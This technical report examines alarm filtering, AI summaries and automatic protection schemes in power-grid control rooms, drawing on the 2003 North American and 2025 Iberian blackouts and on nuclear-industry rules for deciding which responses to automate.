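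The model can also introduce errors when it puts a correct result into words. *Detecting Hallucinations in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Attention Patterns and Semantic Alignment* (2025) identifies this step as a particular difficulty for systems that draw on such databases. FalkorDB, which sells a database for this purpose and would benefit from claiming otherwise, states that "no retrieval architecture eliminates hallucinations".

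EPRI's other publications are more cautious than its slide. Singhvi listed hallucination as a challenge for aLLarMa and asked for answers with references that operators could check. EPRI (2025) tested public language models on power-industry questions, found that accuracy on open-ended questions was sometimes below 50 per cent, and called expert oversight "imperative". Those models did not have aLLarMa's database, so the result does not measure aLLarMa's accuracy, but it does show how many errors the guardrails would have to catch. EPRI Journal advises companies to check the retrieval step separately because good average results can hide failures there.

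The evidence supports the claim that the design reduces hallucinations, but not that it eliminates them. aLLarMa helps with the second kind of error by showing the database's own table beside the model's explanation. To catch the first kind, it would also have to show in plain words what the query looked for, such as "lines that tripped since 14:00", so that an operator could spot that yesterday's outage was missing.

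Asking the model how sure it is would not be a good substitute. *ARGUS* (2026), which diagnoses faults in cloud software, tried this in a prototype, but the model's ratings were a poor guide to whether it was right and varied between runs of the same case. *ARGUS* replaced them with a rating that ordinary code calculates from the steps of the investigation.

### Experiments with operators

An accurate summary can still fail to help operators, for instance because it arrives too late or because they stop reading the alarms beneath it. *AlertGuardian* (2026) describes a summariser for a cloud computing company, where more than a dozen critical alerts could remain after filtering. The summariser uses a language model chosen because it answers quickly, in preference to one that reasons at length. Only experiments with operators can show whether that choice helps them.

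*Managing the unexpected* (2025) divided 92 participants into four groups of 23. One group worked with a rationalised set of alarms and another had support from AI. Measurements in three scenarios included accuracy, how participants acknowledged alarms and how many they silenced. Groups of this size can reveal a large difference in average performance but may miss a rare but serious error. If an AI summary caused one operator in twenty to miss the decisive alarm, there would be a 31 per cent chance that nobody in a group of 23 missed it.

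*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) used a simulated formaldehyde plant. One group had on-screen procedures for every alarm. The other also had a suggestion box that gave a shortened procedure and the root cause of a predicted failure, even before the alarm sounded. If the second group responded faster, the reason could be the shorter text or the earlier warning. A third group that received the same early warning with the full procedures would separate the two effects.

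For grids, a screen that combines the relevant parts of the alarm list, the single-line diagram, the market system and SCADA is worth testing because it might save operators time. *Topic 3 Stage 5 Control Room of the Future* (Goodwin, Vered and colleagues, 2026), which reports the Australian eye-tracking exercise, compares a 2.5-minute alarm investigation with a 6.5-minute task in which the same operator also had to deal with limits on the network. The operator began both tasks with those four applications, but the researchers observed only the existing displays.

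An experiment on summaries should include some that are wrong. Suppose summaries save operators a minute in 95 floods out of 100 and lead them to pursue the wrong cause in the other five. The average response time would improve, and an experiment with only correct summaries would not reveal the harm. Researchers should record how long operators take to make the first correct action, how many find the right cause, and how many notice an alarm that the summary left out or explained wrongly.

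### Judging a filter

A reduction in the number of alarms is the easiest result to report and to achieve, since hiding every alarm gives a reduction of 100 per cent. A fair assessment must also include the share of critical alarms that the filter kept. Suppose a flood of 1,000 messages contains 20 critical alarms, and two filters produce these results.

| | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Lines shown | 50 | 200 |
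| Reduction | 95% | 80% |
| Critical alarms kept | 17 of 20 (85%) | 20 of 20 (100%) |
| Share of lines shown that are critical | 34% | 10% |

Filter A shortened the list more than Filter B, but it hid three critical alarms, any of which might have been decisive. Filter B hid none, but an operator who spends a minute on each line would need more than three hours to read its list. Filter B is the better choice only if the critical alarms also appear near the top. The test should therefore count the critical alarms an operator could reach in time. An alarm inside a closed group should count as kept only if the operator can see the action it requires without opening the group.

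Overall accuracy is misleading for filters, as it was for the learned rankings of rare, severe failures. CSIRO's *Research Topic 3 CROF Stage 2 2023* (2023) tested a program for detecting sudden bursts of alarms at the Australian Energy Market Operator, where alarm rates reached 3,500 a minute. The program classified 99 per cent of the 8,791 minutes in the test correctly and raised only one false alarm, but it missed a quarter of the bursts (71 of 285).

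An average over many floods can also hide one very bad result. If a filter keeps 990 of 1,000 critical alarms across 100 floods, it may have lost one alarm in each of ten floods, or all ten in the same flood. The second result is much worse, so the assessment should include the result for the worst flood as well as the average.

Experienced operators should also decide which alarms were critical, labelling them from the log before seeing how the filter handled them. They should not rely on the configured priority, because a low-priority alarm may be the one that contradicts the obvious explanation. They should include critical alarms that never sounded if a good filter could have inferred them from a site going silent.

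### Floods unlike the recorded ones

A filter can pass all these tests on recorded floods and still fail on a new kind. Logs mostly contain common faults, and a random split puts near copies of the same fault in both the training data and the test data. The filter can then score well by recognising old floods, so a high score is weak evidence that it would handle an unfamiliar fault.

Many matching programs cannot report that a flood is of a new kind. *Unsupervised detection and open-set classification of fast-ramped flexibility activation events* (2021), a study of sudden power changes on grids, distinguishes closed-set methods, which must assign every event to a known type, from open-set methods, which can label an event "unknown". A closed-set program trained on five kinds of flood will label a sixth kind as one of the five.

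A minimum score for a match only rules out floods that look different from earlier ones. Suppose a pipe bursts at the refinery and sets off the same five alarms as the earlier pump failure, in the same order, plus one for the low tank level. Under the scoring rule above, five matches and one gap give 9 points out of 10, so the burst pipe would match the pump failure more closely than the new flood with the failed flow sensor, which scored 6. The program would recommend starting the standby pump, and only the tank alarm would indicate that this was the wrong response.

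The other methods share this weakness. A cause-and-effect map cannot trace alarms to a burst pipe if its designers left burst pipes out. A suppression rule for a shut-down plant is written for a normal shutdown, so it may hide an alarm that is harmless then but serious after a fire.

Engineers can test for this by leaving out every example of one type of fault, training the filter on the rest, and then presenting the missing type. The filter should return "no match" and keep the critical alarms on the screen. They should repeat the test for each type, and also remove the alarms from one site to imitate a loss of power there. For floods that no log contains, Fraunhofer IOSB-AST's *ODAL* describes a German project developing software that generates operating conditions nobody has considered before, partly to test control-room assistants. These scenarios will still omit any fault that the underlying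 simulator cannot represent. When a filter finds no good match, it should therefore stop grouping and return the operator to the full ranked list.

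## Automatic responses already in use and how they fared in real cascades

Ranking and grouping alarms helps only if operators have time to read them, and in the fastest part of a cascade only automatic equipment can react fast enough. Inquiries into the North American blackout of 2003 and the Iberian blackout of 2025 examined where such equipment helped and where it made the blackout worse.

### What machines do without asking

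The table lists the main automatic responses used on power grids. Most of the figures come from the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force and describe North American practice at the time of the 2003 blackout.

| Scheme | Trigger | Action | Speed | Harm if it acts wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line protection | Current and voltage indicate a short circuit | Disconnects the line | Can be under 0.1 seconds | Other lines have to carry the power |
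| Backup line protection | The same signs from farther away | Disconnects the line if nearer protection has not cleared the fault | 1 to 2 seconds | The same, often when other lines are already full |
| Generator protection | Voltage, frequency or current outside the machine's limits | Disconnects the generator | Milliseconds to seconds | The grid loses power and voltage support |
| Low-frequency load shedding | Frequency below a set level, such as 59.3 Hz on a 60 Hz grid | Cuts off customers in steps | Usually under a second per step | Customers lose power needlessly, and frequency may rise too far |
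| Low-voltage load shedding | Local voltage below about 89 to 92 per cent of normal | Cuts off several hundred MW in a city, in steps | After several seconds | Customers lose power needlessly, and voltage may rise too far |
| Remedial action scheme | Loss of specified equipment | Trips chosen generators or customers | Fast enough to act before protection | Generation and demand may no longer match |

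Automatic protection is designed mainly to prevent equipment damage. A generator that disconnects in time is undamaged and can help restore power afterwards, but the grid loses its output in the meantime.

Low-frequency load shedding is meant for a region that has broken away from the rest of the grid with too little generation. Suppose the region has 1,000 MW of demand and 800 MW of generation. Its frequency falls, the scheme cuts off 200 MW of demand, and generation and demand balance again. If the region has only 600 MW of generation, shedding 30 per cent of demand still leaves it 100 MW short, and the frequency keeps falling. North American rules at the time called for schemes that could shed at least 25 to 30 per cent of demand.

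In July 2025, an overloaded line disconnected in the Czech Republic and part of the country broke away from the grid. According to *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026), by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid companies, load shedding could not stop the fall in frequency because the imbalance was too large. The area collapsed immediately.

If a neighbourhood uses 10 MW while its rooftop solar panels produce 12 MW, disconnecting it takes 2 MW away from the grid. A load-shedding scheme designed when power flowed only towards customers can therefore worsen the shortage it is meant to relieve, unless it first checks which way the power is flowing.

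Remedial action schemes are narrower still, because each responds to particular losses that engineers have studied. The scheme in the three-line example cuts 20 MW of generation and 20 MW of demand when one line fails. If a faulty signal triggers it while all three lines are working, some customers lose power unnecessarily. If it cuts the generation but not the demand, the grid is 20 MW short.

### Why voltage rose in Spain

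At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power, affecting more than 50 million people. It was Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years and the first caused by excessive voltage, according to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a briefing by the 49 experts who investigated it.

Voltage on an alternating-current grid depends largely on reactive power, which moves back and forth between the equipment and the grid without doing useful work. Producing reactive power raises the voltage, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. The power engineer Bialek explains in *Iberian blackout* that a transmission line produces reactive power in proportion to the square of its voltage, which hardly changes, and absorbs it in proportion to the square of its current, which changes a lot.

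Voltage can rise too high when lines are lightly loaded, because they then absorb less reactive power. Suppose a line produces 60 units of reactive power and absorbs 100 at full current. It absorbs a net 40 units, which lowers the voltage. At half the current it absorbs only a quarter as much, 25 units, so it produces a net 35 units and raises the voltage.

In the half hour before the blackout, Spain's grid had two periods of oscillation, when power swung back and forth. Operators in Spain and France followed an agreed procedure to damp the oscillations. According to Bialek, the main steps were reconnecting ten high-voltage lines, reducing exports to France and switching off some shunt reactors, which are coils that absorb reactive power. The oscillations died away, but each step raised the voltage.

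People carried out these routine responses, which had their intended effects. The UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) concludes that grid companies should look for unintended effects of established procedures as the grid changes. Automating this procedure would have made it faster without removing the side effect.

### Seventy-nine seconds

Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* gives a detailed sequence based on the panel's 472-page report.

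| Time | What happened | What acted |
|---|---|---|
| 12:03 to 12:08 | Power swings back and forth, mainly within Spain and Portugal | Operators |
| 12:19 to 12:22 | A slower oscillation develops across Europe | Operators |
| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts to rise as large wind and solar plants cut output by about 500 MW | Plant controls |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, disconnecting 355 MW of generation | Overvoltage protection |
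| 12:33:16 | Another 727 MW disconnects near Badajoz | Generators' protection |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | A further 928 MW disconnects in several provinces | Partly overvoltage protection |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe | Load shedding |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France trip | Line protection |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France disconnects and the collapse is complete | Protection |

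Voltage had been rising for 57 seconds when the first large trip came, and synchronism was failing 22 seconds after that.

There was no spectacular failure in the first minute. Wind and solar plants in Spain operated at a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in proportion to the power they generated. A plant that absorbs 20 units at 100 MW absorbs only 10 at 50 MW, whatever the voltage. When the plants cut their output, they therefore did less to hold the voltage down just as it was rising. Smaller wind and solar units lost another 208 MW, and local networks drew about 317 MW more from the main grid, partly because rooftop panels had tripped.

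More spinning machinery would probably not have prevented the grid's collapse. Heavy generators store energy in their rotation, and this inertia slows changes in frequency. But the panel's simulations showed that Spain and Portugal would have lost synchronism even with much more inertia.

### Reactors that needed a manual switch

Spain had shunt reactors that could have lowered the voltage, but only about 58 per cent of their capacity was connected at 12:32, according to ENTSO-E. Operators had to connect the rest by hand and could not do so in time. They had disconnected some of those reactors only minutes earlier, when the oscillations made the voltage dip.

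Power Magazine summarises the panel's recommendation as automatic control of shunt reactors. Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026) describes a more cautious version, in which grid companies analyse such situations in detail and consider a common European approach. Either way, the case for automating the switching is strong, because substations already measure the voltage that would trigger it and operators would have had less than a minute to do it themselves.

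Red Eléctrica, which runs Spain's transmission grid, had already disputed how much the reactors could have done. Its *The SO presents its report* (2025) argues that reactors and capacitors worked correctly but are static devices, unsuitable for replacing the dynamic control that some generators were obliged to provide. A reactor is switched on or off, so it changes the voltage in steps. A generator with a voltage regulator can adjust continuously and absorb more reactive power as the voltage rises.

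The unused reactors could not have followed every voltage movement in the last few seconds, but connecting them during the first 57 seconds would have left more room before generators began to trip. The panel's simulations showed that a larger reactive power margin could have prevented the cascade. How much the unused reactors could have added to that margin depends on where they were, because voltage is largely local.

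Automatic switching would need careful tuning. The slower oscillation had a period of about five seconds, and a controller that reacted to each dip and peak could have switched reactors on and off repeatedly. A deadband and a delay longer than one period could prevent this, but too long a delay would again make the response too slow. Transformers that automatically adjust voltage in local networks also wait before acting, and Bialek names those delays as one reason for the slow response.

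Spain is now buying both kinds of equipment. A plan from MITECO, the energy ministry, includes twenty new reactors, eight magnetically controlled ones that allow finer adjustment, and four electronic voltage-control devices.

### The voltage control that generators owed

Large conventional power stations were supposed to supply the dynamic control. Under the Spanish rules, they had to match the required reactive power at least 75 per cent of the time, and the panel found that some did not. The rules did not specify how quickly a generator had to respond, and falling short had no economic consequence.

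Red Eléctrica (2026) points to simulations by panel members from outside the company, in which the blackout did not happen if these generators absorbed more reactive power. It also stresses that the panel did not list the company's scheduling of power stations among the causes. Bolsamania's *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón* (2026) reports that the generators' trade association instead blames Red Eléctrica for operating that day with the year's lowest level of synchronous generation, the conventional kind that turns in step with the grid. Bialek counts only ten conventional plants providing dynamic control, few of them in the south, where the trouble began.

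Both explanations can be true, since a grid with few such plants depends more on each one. The panel had no mandate to assign legal responsibility, which is still unsettled. El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026) reported on 3 December that the Spanish regulator, CNMC, was preparing its first fines, for minor breaches. The most serious cases include those against Red Eléctrica's parent company and the utility Iberdrola.

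pv magazine reports that operators had no real-time monitoring of the gap between the reactive power the grid required and the amount generators supplied. Red Eléctrica had planned the day assuming that every generator would supply the required amount, although Enlit reports that similar mismatches had occurred before. An automatic response that operators rely on needs its own measurement and alarm, just as an alarm program does.

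Spain has since begun to bring wind and solar plants into voltage control. From 17 March 2026, plants that passed a test could follow instructions from Red Eléctrica in real time. Acosta (2026) reports in *Red Eléctrica habilita ya 15 GW de renovables para dar un empujón* that 15 GW of the 32.5 GW eligible had qualified by late October. Qualified plants can provide the service when the grid needs it, but not all do so continuously.

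### Generators that disconnected themselves

Once the large trips began, the generators' own protection drove the cascade. Each plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, and the lines that had carried its output absorbed less because they were carrying less. This raised the voltage further, and the next plant reached its limit.

Disconnecting can be the right response for a single plant, because excessive voltage damages equipment, but some plants disconnected too early. Red Eléctrica counts at least nine incorrect disconnections, which happened while the transmission grid's voltage was still within its permitted range. Red Eléctrica has a stake in the matter, but the panel also found many protection settings that broke the rules or did not suit the needs of the grid. Some plants had thresholds below the required level. Others tripped without the short delay that would have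 let a brief peak pass, or measured the voltage away from their grid connection point.

The cause of other trips is less clear, so it would be wrong to attribute the whole 2.5 GW loss to bad settings. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* reports that investigators did not know what caused most of the trips in the last second or so, and in 2026 Bialek still describes many causes as unknown.

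Even correct protection settings would have left little margin. Spanish rules allowed the 400 kV grid to reach 435 kV at times, while generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. The margin was at most 5 kV, and zero for some plants. With the 420 kV ceiling used elsewhere in Europe, the same generators would have had a margin of 15 to 20 kV. Reviewers checking each plant's protection separately could have approved every plant without noticing how small the margin was.

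Red Eléctrica describes the incorrect trips as at least an N-9 event, far beyond the N-1 criterion. The trips happened within seconds of each other and were linked, because the same rise in voltage reached all the plants and each trip added to it. Planning studies that treat generator failures as independent will greatly underestimate the chance of losing several at once.

### Load shedding with the wrong trigger

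Load shedding began at about 12:33:19, when the frequency in Spain and Portugal had fallen far enough to trigger it. Power Magazine reports that the schemes in both countries worked as intended. They could not stop the collapse because they were designed for a shortage of generation, and the underlying problem was excessive voltage.

Load shedding may even have worsened the overvoltage. Customers' equipment usually absorbs reactive power, so disconnecting customers removes that absorption. It also reduces the flow on the lines that supplied them, which raises the voltage further. If the scheme disconnects 100 MW of customers who were absorbing 20 units of reactive power, the frequency improves, but the extra 20 units left on the grid raise the voltage and can trip more generators. Bialek describes this effect occurring in the final seconds, when the grid probably could no longer be saved.

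A scheme for high voltage would need different actions, such as connecting reactors or making generators absorb more reactive power. The panel recommended updating the automatic defence plans to detect rapid voltage changes and act on them before the standard measures fail. A grid company would then need rules for cases where frequency is low and voltage is high, because shedding load to raise the frequency also raises the voltage.

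### Relays that spread the 2003 blackout

In Ohio in 2003, unlike in Spain, the initial problem was heavy load and low voltage, but protection again caused much of the damage. FirstEnergy's operators had lost their alarms, and with them their best chance to act early. At 16:05:57 a backup relay, known as a zone 3 relay, disconnected the Sammis-Star line, the last high-capacity route into northern Ohio from the south-east. The relay tripped because the line was overloaded, although it had no fault.

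Such relays divide voltage by current to calculate apparent impedance. A short circuit lowers the voltage and raises the current, so the impedance drops sharply. A relay might be set to trip a line when the impedance falls below 0.45 of its normal value. A distant short circuit with 60 per cent of normal voltage and 150 per cent of normal current gives 0.6 / 1.5 = 0.4, and the relay should trip if nearer protection has failed. An overload with 80 per cent of normal voltage and twice the normal current also gives 0.8 / 2 = 0.4, so the relay trips in that case too.

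Real relays also use the angle between voltage and current, which normally helps them distinguish a heavy load from a fault. But reactive power flow on Sammis-Star had grown almost tenfold during the day, which made the overload look more like a fault.

Zone 3 relays, and some others set to behave like them, tripped another thirteen important lines in under five minutes. The relays all operated as set. The Task Force concluded that they did not cause the blackout but greatly expanded it and sped it up. Without those trips, each overloaded line might have lasted 20 to 30 minutes before it sagged into something, and people or other automatic schemes might have had between 15 minutes and an hour to act. One line in the area had carried 160 to 180 per cent of its normal rating for 20 minutes before it tripped.

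More than 500 generating units and 400 lines tripped in the eight minutes after the Sammis-Star line tripped, most of them in the last 12 seconds. NERC concluded that grid companies cannot always expect operators to analyse and correct a failure of that size within minutes. It recommended that zone 3 relays not trip a line loaded at or below 150 per cent of its emergency rating, even when the voltage is 85 per cent of normal.

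In the three-line example, protection set at 140 MW started the cascade when the two surviving lines carried 150 MW each. If 140 MW is the emergency rating, NERC's rule would keep both lines connected up to at least 210 MW. The city would still have power, and operators would have some time to reduce the flow before the conductors heated up and sagged. But keeping the lines connected would increase the risk of damage if nobody reduced the flow.

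Relays also helped to contain the 2003 blackout. They quickly tripped several long lines in Pennsylvania, which separated the failing region from the rest of the grid and let the rest recover. A rule that made all relays trip more slowly could have let the disturbance spread farther. The Task Force simulated schemes for splitting the grid at chosen boundaries and found that they would not have worked that day.

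### The load shedding that Ohio lacked

Cleveland and Akron had no automatic low-voltage load shedding. NERC found a "high probability" that such a scheme could have confined the outage to that area. The Task Force said more cautiously that shedding 1,500 MW there before the Sammis-Star line tripped might have prevented the blackout, which eventually cut off 61,800 MW, about 40 times as much.

NERC's estimates of the load shedding needed were higher. It calculated that shedding 2,000 MW after the third major line failed at 15:41, or 2,500 MW after a later failure at an Akron substation, could have halted the cascade. FirstEnergy could not shed enough load by hand. An automatic scheme would have had a large advantage over its operators because it would have measured the voltage directly instead of depending on the stalled alarm program.

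The benefit depends on when the scheme would have acted. The Task Force's modelling suggests that the voltage might have triggered it by 16:09:06, when another major line tripped at about 80 per cent of normal voltage. But the Task Force also concluded that, because of the relays, neither people nor automatic schemes could have limited the cascade after 16:05:57. If so, a scheme that waited until 16:09 would have been three minutes too late. Engineers would have had to set the trigger voltage high enough for the scheme to act before Sammis-Star tripped, and a higher trigger also cuts off customers unnecessarily more often.

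Low-frequency load shedding cut off about 25,000 MW across the region that afternoon. In New England and the Canadian Maritime Provinces, it helped keep most customers supplied after those areas separated from the rest of the grid. It was less successful elsewhere, partly because the whole region was oscillating and generators were disconnecting while load was being shed. If a scheme sheds 200 MW to cover a 200 MW shortage and a 300 MW generator then trips, the region is left 300 MW short, which is worse than before.

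Some of those generator trips were unnecessary. Engineers had set some undervoltage relays to disconnect generators at 90 per cent of normal voltage or higher, but the Task Force recommended setting them no higher than 80 per cent. At 90 per cent, a generator could disconnect at about the same voltage where load shedding would start to help. The settings for disconnecting load, lines and generators have to work in sequence, but different companies often choose them.

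### How far the record supports automation

In both blackouts, the final stage was so fast that only an automatic response could have acted in time. If a person had needed to make every decision, the grid would have collapsed before anyone gave an order.

The Spanish load shedding and the Ohio relays worked as specified, so they would have passed a test that only compared them with their specifications. They failed because the specifications did not cover the conditions that occurred, which were excessive voltage in Spain and a severe overload without a fault in Ohio. Making the same schemes faster or more reliable would not have helped.

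The blackout was the first of its kind, but it combined mostly familiar problems. The panel noted that the causes closely resembled those of a 2024 incident in south-eastern Europe, and Science Media Centre España quotes the chair of ENTSO-E's board as saying of voltage control, "it's something we've been able to do for decades". Engineers could therefore have simulated rising voltage together with early generator trips before a blackout of this kind had happened.

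As with alarm floods, inquiries seldom cover cases that went well, such as relays that cleared a short circuit before anyone noticed, so we cannot infer from the two blackouts how often automatic schemes do harm.

Smaller failures can fill some of that gap. The panel recommended that grid companies investigate every unexpected generator trip during normal operation, to find wrong settings before a cascade occurs. CNMC (2026) similarly advised more regular inspection of protection systems after their first certification. A plant that disconnects at the wrong voltage when the grid is stable does little harm, and engineers can then correct the setting and check other plants for the same error.

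## Choosing which responses to delegate

Delegating a response means letting a machine carry it out without a person approving it each time. Automatic responses can contain a blackout or spread it, so designers have to decide on each response separately. A response such as "connect this reactor when the voltage stays above 430 kV for ten seconds" is specific enough to judge, but "control the voltage" is too broad because it covers dozens of actions with different risks.

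### Six questions about each response

1. Can a person act in time?
2. Can the machine recognise the trigger reliably?
3. Have engineers tested the action in the conditions where the machine would take it?
4. Can someone undo it?
5. How much harm would a wrong action do?
6. Does it interact with other automatic actions?

If a person cannot act in time, engineers have to automate the response or change the system to allow more time for it. The American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (1984) gave designers of nuclear plants the same options. A grid company can gain time by running its lines at lower flows, so that the first failure leaves a smaller overload. Changing the system to allow more time may be the only good option if people are too slow and the automatic trigger is unreliable.

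Using several instruments can make a trigger more reliable. If each of three sensors gives a false high reading 1 per cent of the time and the machine acts only when at least two read high, false triggers fall to about 0.03 per cent. But this assumes that the sensors fail independently, and one calibration error could affect all three. Extra sensors would not have helped the Ohio relays, whose measurements were accurate but fitted both a short circuit and an overload.

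Tests should include actions that stop halfway. Guidance on digital safety systems from the US nuclear regulator, NRC (2024), gives the example of an emergency cooling system that only partly starts while the display indicates success. Operators may take longer to resolve this than if nothing had started.

An action is easy to undo only if its effects are easy to undo too. An operator can close a generator's breaker again in seconds, but the generator may need hours to restart. Where a wrong action could do serious harm, engineers can limit its size, for example by requiring a person's approval before an automatic scheme disconnects more than 20 MW.

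Interactions are easy to miss because each scheme can work correctly alone. Suppose the voltage is 4 kV too high and two controllers each connect a reactor that lowers it by 4 kV. The voltage is now 4 kV too low, so both disconnect their reactors and the cycle starts again. If one controller waits five seconds and the other fifteen, the first will correct the voltage before the second acts. NRC also warns that connections between digital systems make shared faults harder to find, and that a fault in one platform controlling several functions could trigger unwanted actions.

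### How much time a person needs

Nuclear regulators have detailed rules about when a design may rely on a person to act. Under the UK nuclear regulator ONR's guidance *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a plant should need no human action for about 30 minutes after the control room learns that a safety system has to act. Operators use that time to detect the problem, diagnose it and plan what to do.

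Suppose engineers estimate that operators need 18 minutes to detect and diagnose a problem and plan a response, and another four to carry it out. The safety system has to start within 40 minutes. In the safety analysis, engineers are not allowed to assume that operators begin the action before minute 30, so the assumed finish is minute 34, six minutes before the limit. If the system had to start within 25 minutes, the design would fail the rule, even though the engineers estimate that operators would finish in 22. A new plant would then normally need an automatic start. The owners of an existing plant could ask for an exception but would have to justify it.

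ONR acknowledges that the 30 minutes did not come from a systematic study of how long operators take. The rule is based on the assumption that operators are most likely to make mistakes just after an event begins, when they are under stress and face many alarms. During that time, they may still start a safety system early or step in if one fails, but they should not be able to turn off a system that is working correctly while the signal that triggers it persists. The operators at Three Mile Island made that kind of mistake when they cut the emergency cooling within five minutes.

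Shorter times can be reasonable for simple tasks. ONR's example is a crane driver who is already controlling the load, has a clear alarm and always responds by stopping. Actions elsewhere on the site may need longer, and International Atomic Energy Agency guidance suggests 60 minutes. ONR does not restart the 30 minutes when new information arrives. That seems less suitable for a cascade, in which a second failure can make the first diagnosis wrong.

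An older US method bases the minimum time on how often engineers expect the event. *A Study of Time Response for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2014) gives these figures from the 1994 edition of the American Nuclear Society's standard, where n is the number of separate manipulations in an action.

| Expected frequency at one reactor | Minutes to diagnose | Minutes to act | Total if n = 1 |
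|---|---|---|---|
| At least once in 10 years | 5 | 1 + n | 7 |
| Between once in 10 and once in 100 years | 10 | 3 + n | 14 |
| Less than once in 100 years | 20 | 5 + n | 26 |

The choice of rule makes a large difference. Lee and colleagues, who work for a Korean plant designer, apply the method to a break in a pipe that carries coolant out of the reactor system. The break counts as frequent at Korean plants, which gives seven minutes, but the plants' safety analyses assume 30. It counts as less frequent in the American design on which the plants are based, which gives 14 minutes, yet the regulator accepted ten. Lee and colleagues consider 30 minutes too conservative, but they call for checks before Korean plants adopt the shorter times.

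The times came from simulator measurements. NRC (2016) cautions that they may not suit digital control rooms because engineers validated them with analogue controls. The current edition, the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), covers how to calculate, validate and track the time limits.

In its review, the NRC compares the time available with the time operators need plus a margin for error. One acceptable margin is the longest time they would need to recover from any single plausible mistake. Suppose operators have 20 minutes, engineers estimate that they need 12, and the longest recovery takes five. In a simulator, four crews take 9, 11, 12 and 16 minutes. Their average matches the estimate and passes at 12 + 5 = 17 minutes, but the slowest crew needs 16 + 5 = 21, so the action fails. The NRC advises designers to consider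 automation if they cannot make a manual action work.

Grid companies could use the same test if they timed all their crews during simulated alarm floods.

### Automating part of a response

A response that is too slow by hand may need only partial automation. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four functions that designers can automate separately: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. For an overloaded line, these are reading the flows, predicting what will fail next, choosing to reduce generation, and sending the command. A protective relay automates all four functions, while contingency analysis automates only the first two.

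If software collected on one screen the information that the Australian operator had to find in ten windows, the operator might be fast enough to make the decision without delegating it. The operator would then depend on the software to collect the right information.

Parasuraman and colleagues also use a ten-level scale for how much a machine does.

| Level | What the machine does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help |
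| 2 to 4 | Offers all the options, a short list or a single recommendation |
| 5 | Acts if a person approves |
| 6 | Acts after a set time unless a person vetoes it |
| 7 | Acts, then always reports |
| 8 and 9 | Acts, and reports only if someone asks (8) or if its own rules call for it (9) |
| 10 | Acts without reporting or allowing anyone to intervene |

The scale is useful for describing a design but not for predicting how well people will work with it. After twenty years of realistic simulator studies of process control, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that models like it had shown little use in predicting performance. So a designer cannot assume that moving from level 6 to level 5 makes a design safer.

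### Approval, veto and report

Approval (level 5) and veto (level 6) differ most when the operator does nothing. If a busy operator doesn't respond, the system holds the action under approval but carries it out under veto. Designers should therefore ask whether acting or not acting would do less harm if nobody answered. Approval suits an action that can wait and is dangerous if wrong, while a veto suits one that is usually right and becomes useless if late.

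Operators can approve an automated action without noticing a problem with it. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, asked 30 Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight simulated descents, each with a conflict either in air traffic control's instructions or in how the automation carried them out. The pilots often missed the conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so did not stop the automation. They were most likely to miss a conflict in how the automation carried out an instruction when it did more than they expected. An approval screen should therefore list every action that will follow, including automatic ones. "Open line 4" is incomplete if opening line 4 also triggers a scheme that disconnects a generator.

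In *Automation management strategies*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, most preferred to approve the automation's actions in advance. Their preference shifted towards letting it act on its own when time pressure or workload was high, which is also when a person has the least chance to check what it is doing.

A veto is empty if the window is shorter than the time the operator needs to understand the case. Suppose a machine announces that it will cut off a district in 30 seconds, and checking takes two and a half minutes. The operator can let the action through unchecked or block it unchecked, and blocking it could stop the one action that would save the grid. A useful window has to satisfy two limits:

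time to understand < veto window < time until harm − time for the action to work

If harm is 12 minutes away, the action takes two minutes to work, and an operator needs two and a half minutes to understand a request, the window can be anywhere from two and a half to ten minutes. In Spain, voltage rose for only 57 seconds before the first large generator trip, so no window could have met both limits. Operators also need more time when several requests arrive at once. An operator who spends two and a half minutes on each of six requests finishes after 15 minutes, so a ten-minute window is too short for the last two.

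If no window works, people can still decide beforehand by approving the trigger, the action and its limits on a quiet day, and switching the scheme on only when the grid is in a condition they have studied.

Automation that acts and then reports (level 7) suits actions that are easy to undo. The report should include the trigger, what the machine did, whether it worked and how to reverse it. If the action worked and nobody needs to respond, the report is an event. If the action failed or used up the last standby equipment, the operator needs an alarm.

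### Comparing the costs

A simple calculation can help with cases that the six questions leave close. Let p be the chance that the machine's action is right, q the chance that a person would act in time, H the harm that the right action averts and C the cost of a wrong action. On average, a machine that acts without approval is worth pH − (1 − p)C each time it acts. Leaving those cases to a person is worth pqH. Delegation is better if the machine's value is higher, which simplifies to:

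p(1 − q)H > (1 − p)C

The left side is the harm the machine averts when a person would have been too late, and the right side is the average harm from its mistakes.

| Case | p | q | H | C | Left side | Right side | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little time to act | 0.98 | 0.10 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 882 | 20 | Machine |
| Plenty of time, costly mistakes | 0.98 | 0.95 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 49 | 100 | Person |
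| Little time, many false triggers | 0.50 | 0.10 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 450 | 500 | Person |

The second result is sensitive to p. If the machine were right 99.1 per cent of the time, the left side would be about 50 and the right side 45, which favours the machine. Few companies will have enough real emergencies on record to tell whether a machine is right 98 or 99.1 per cent of the time.

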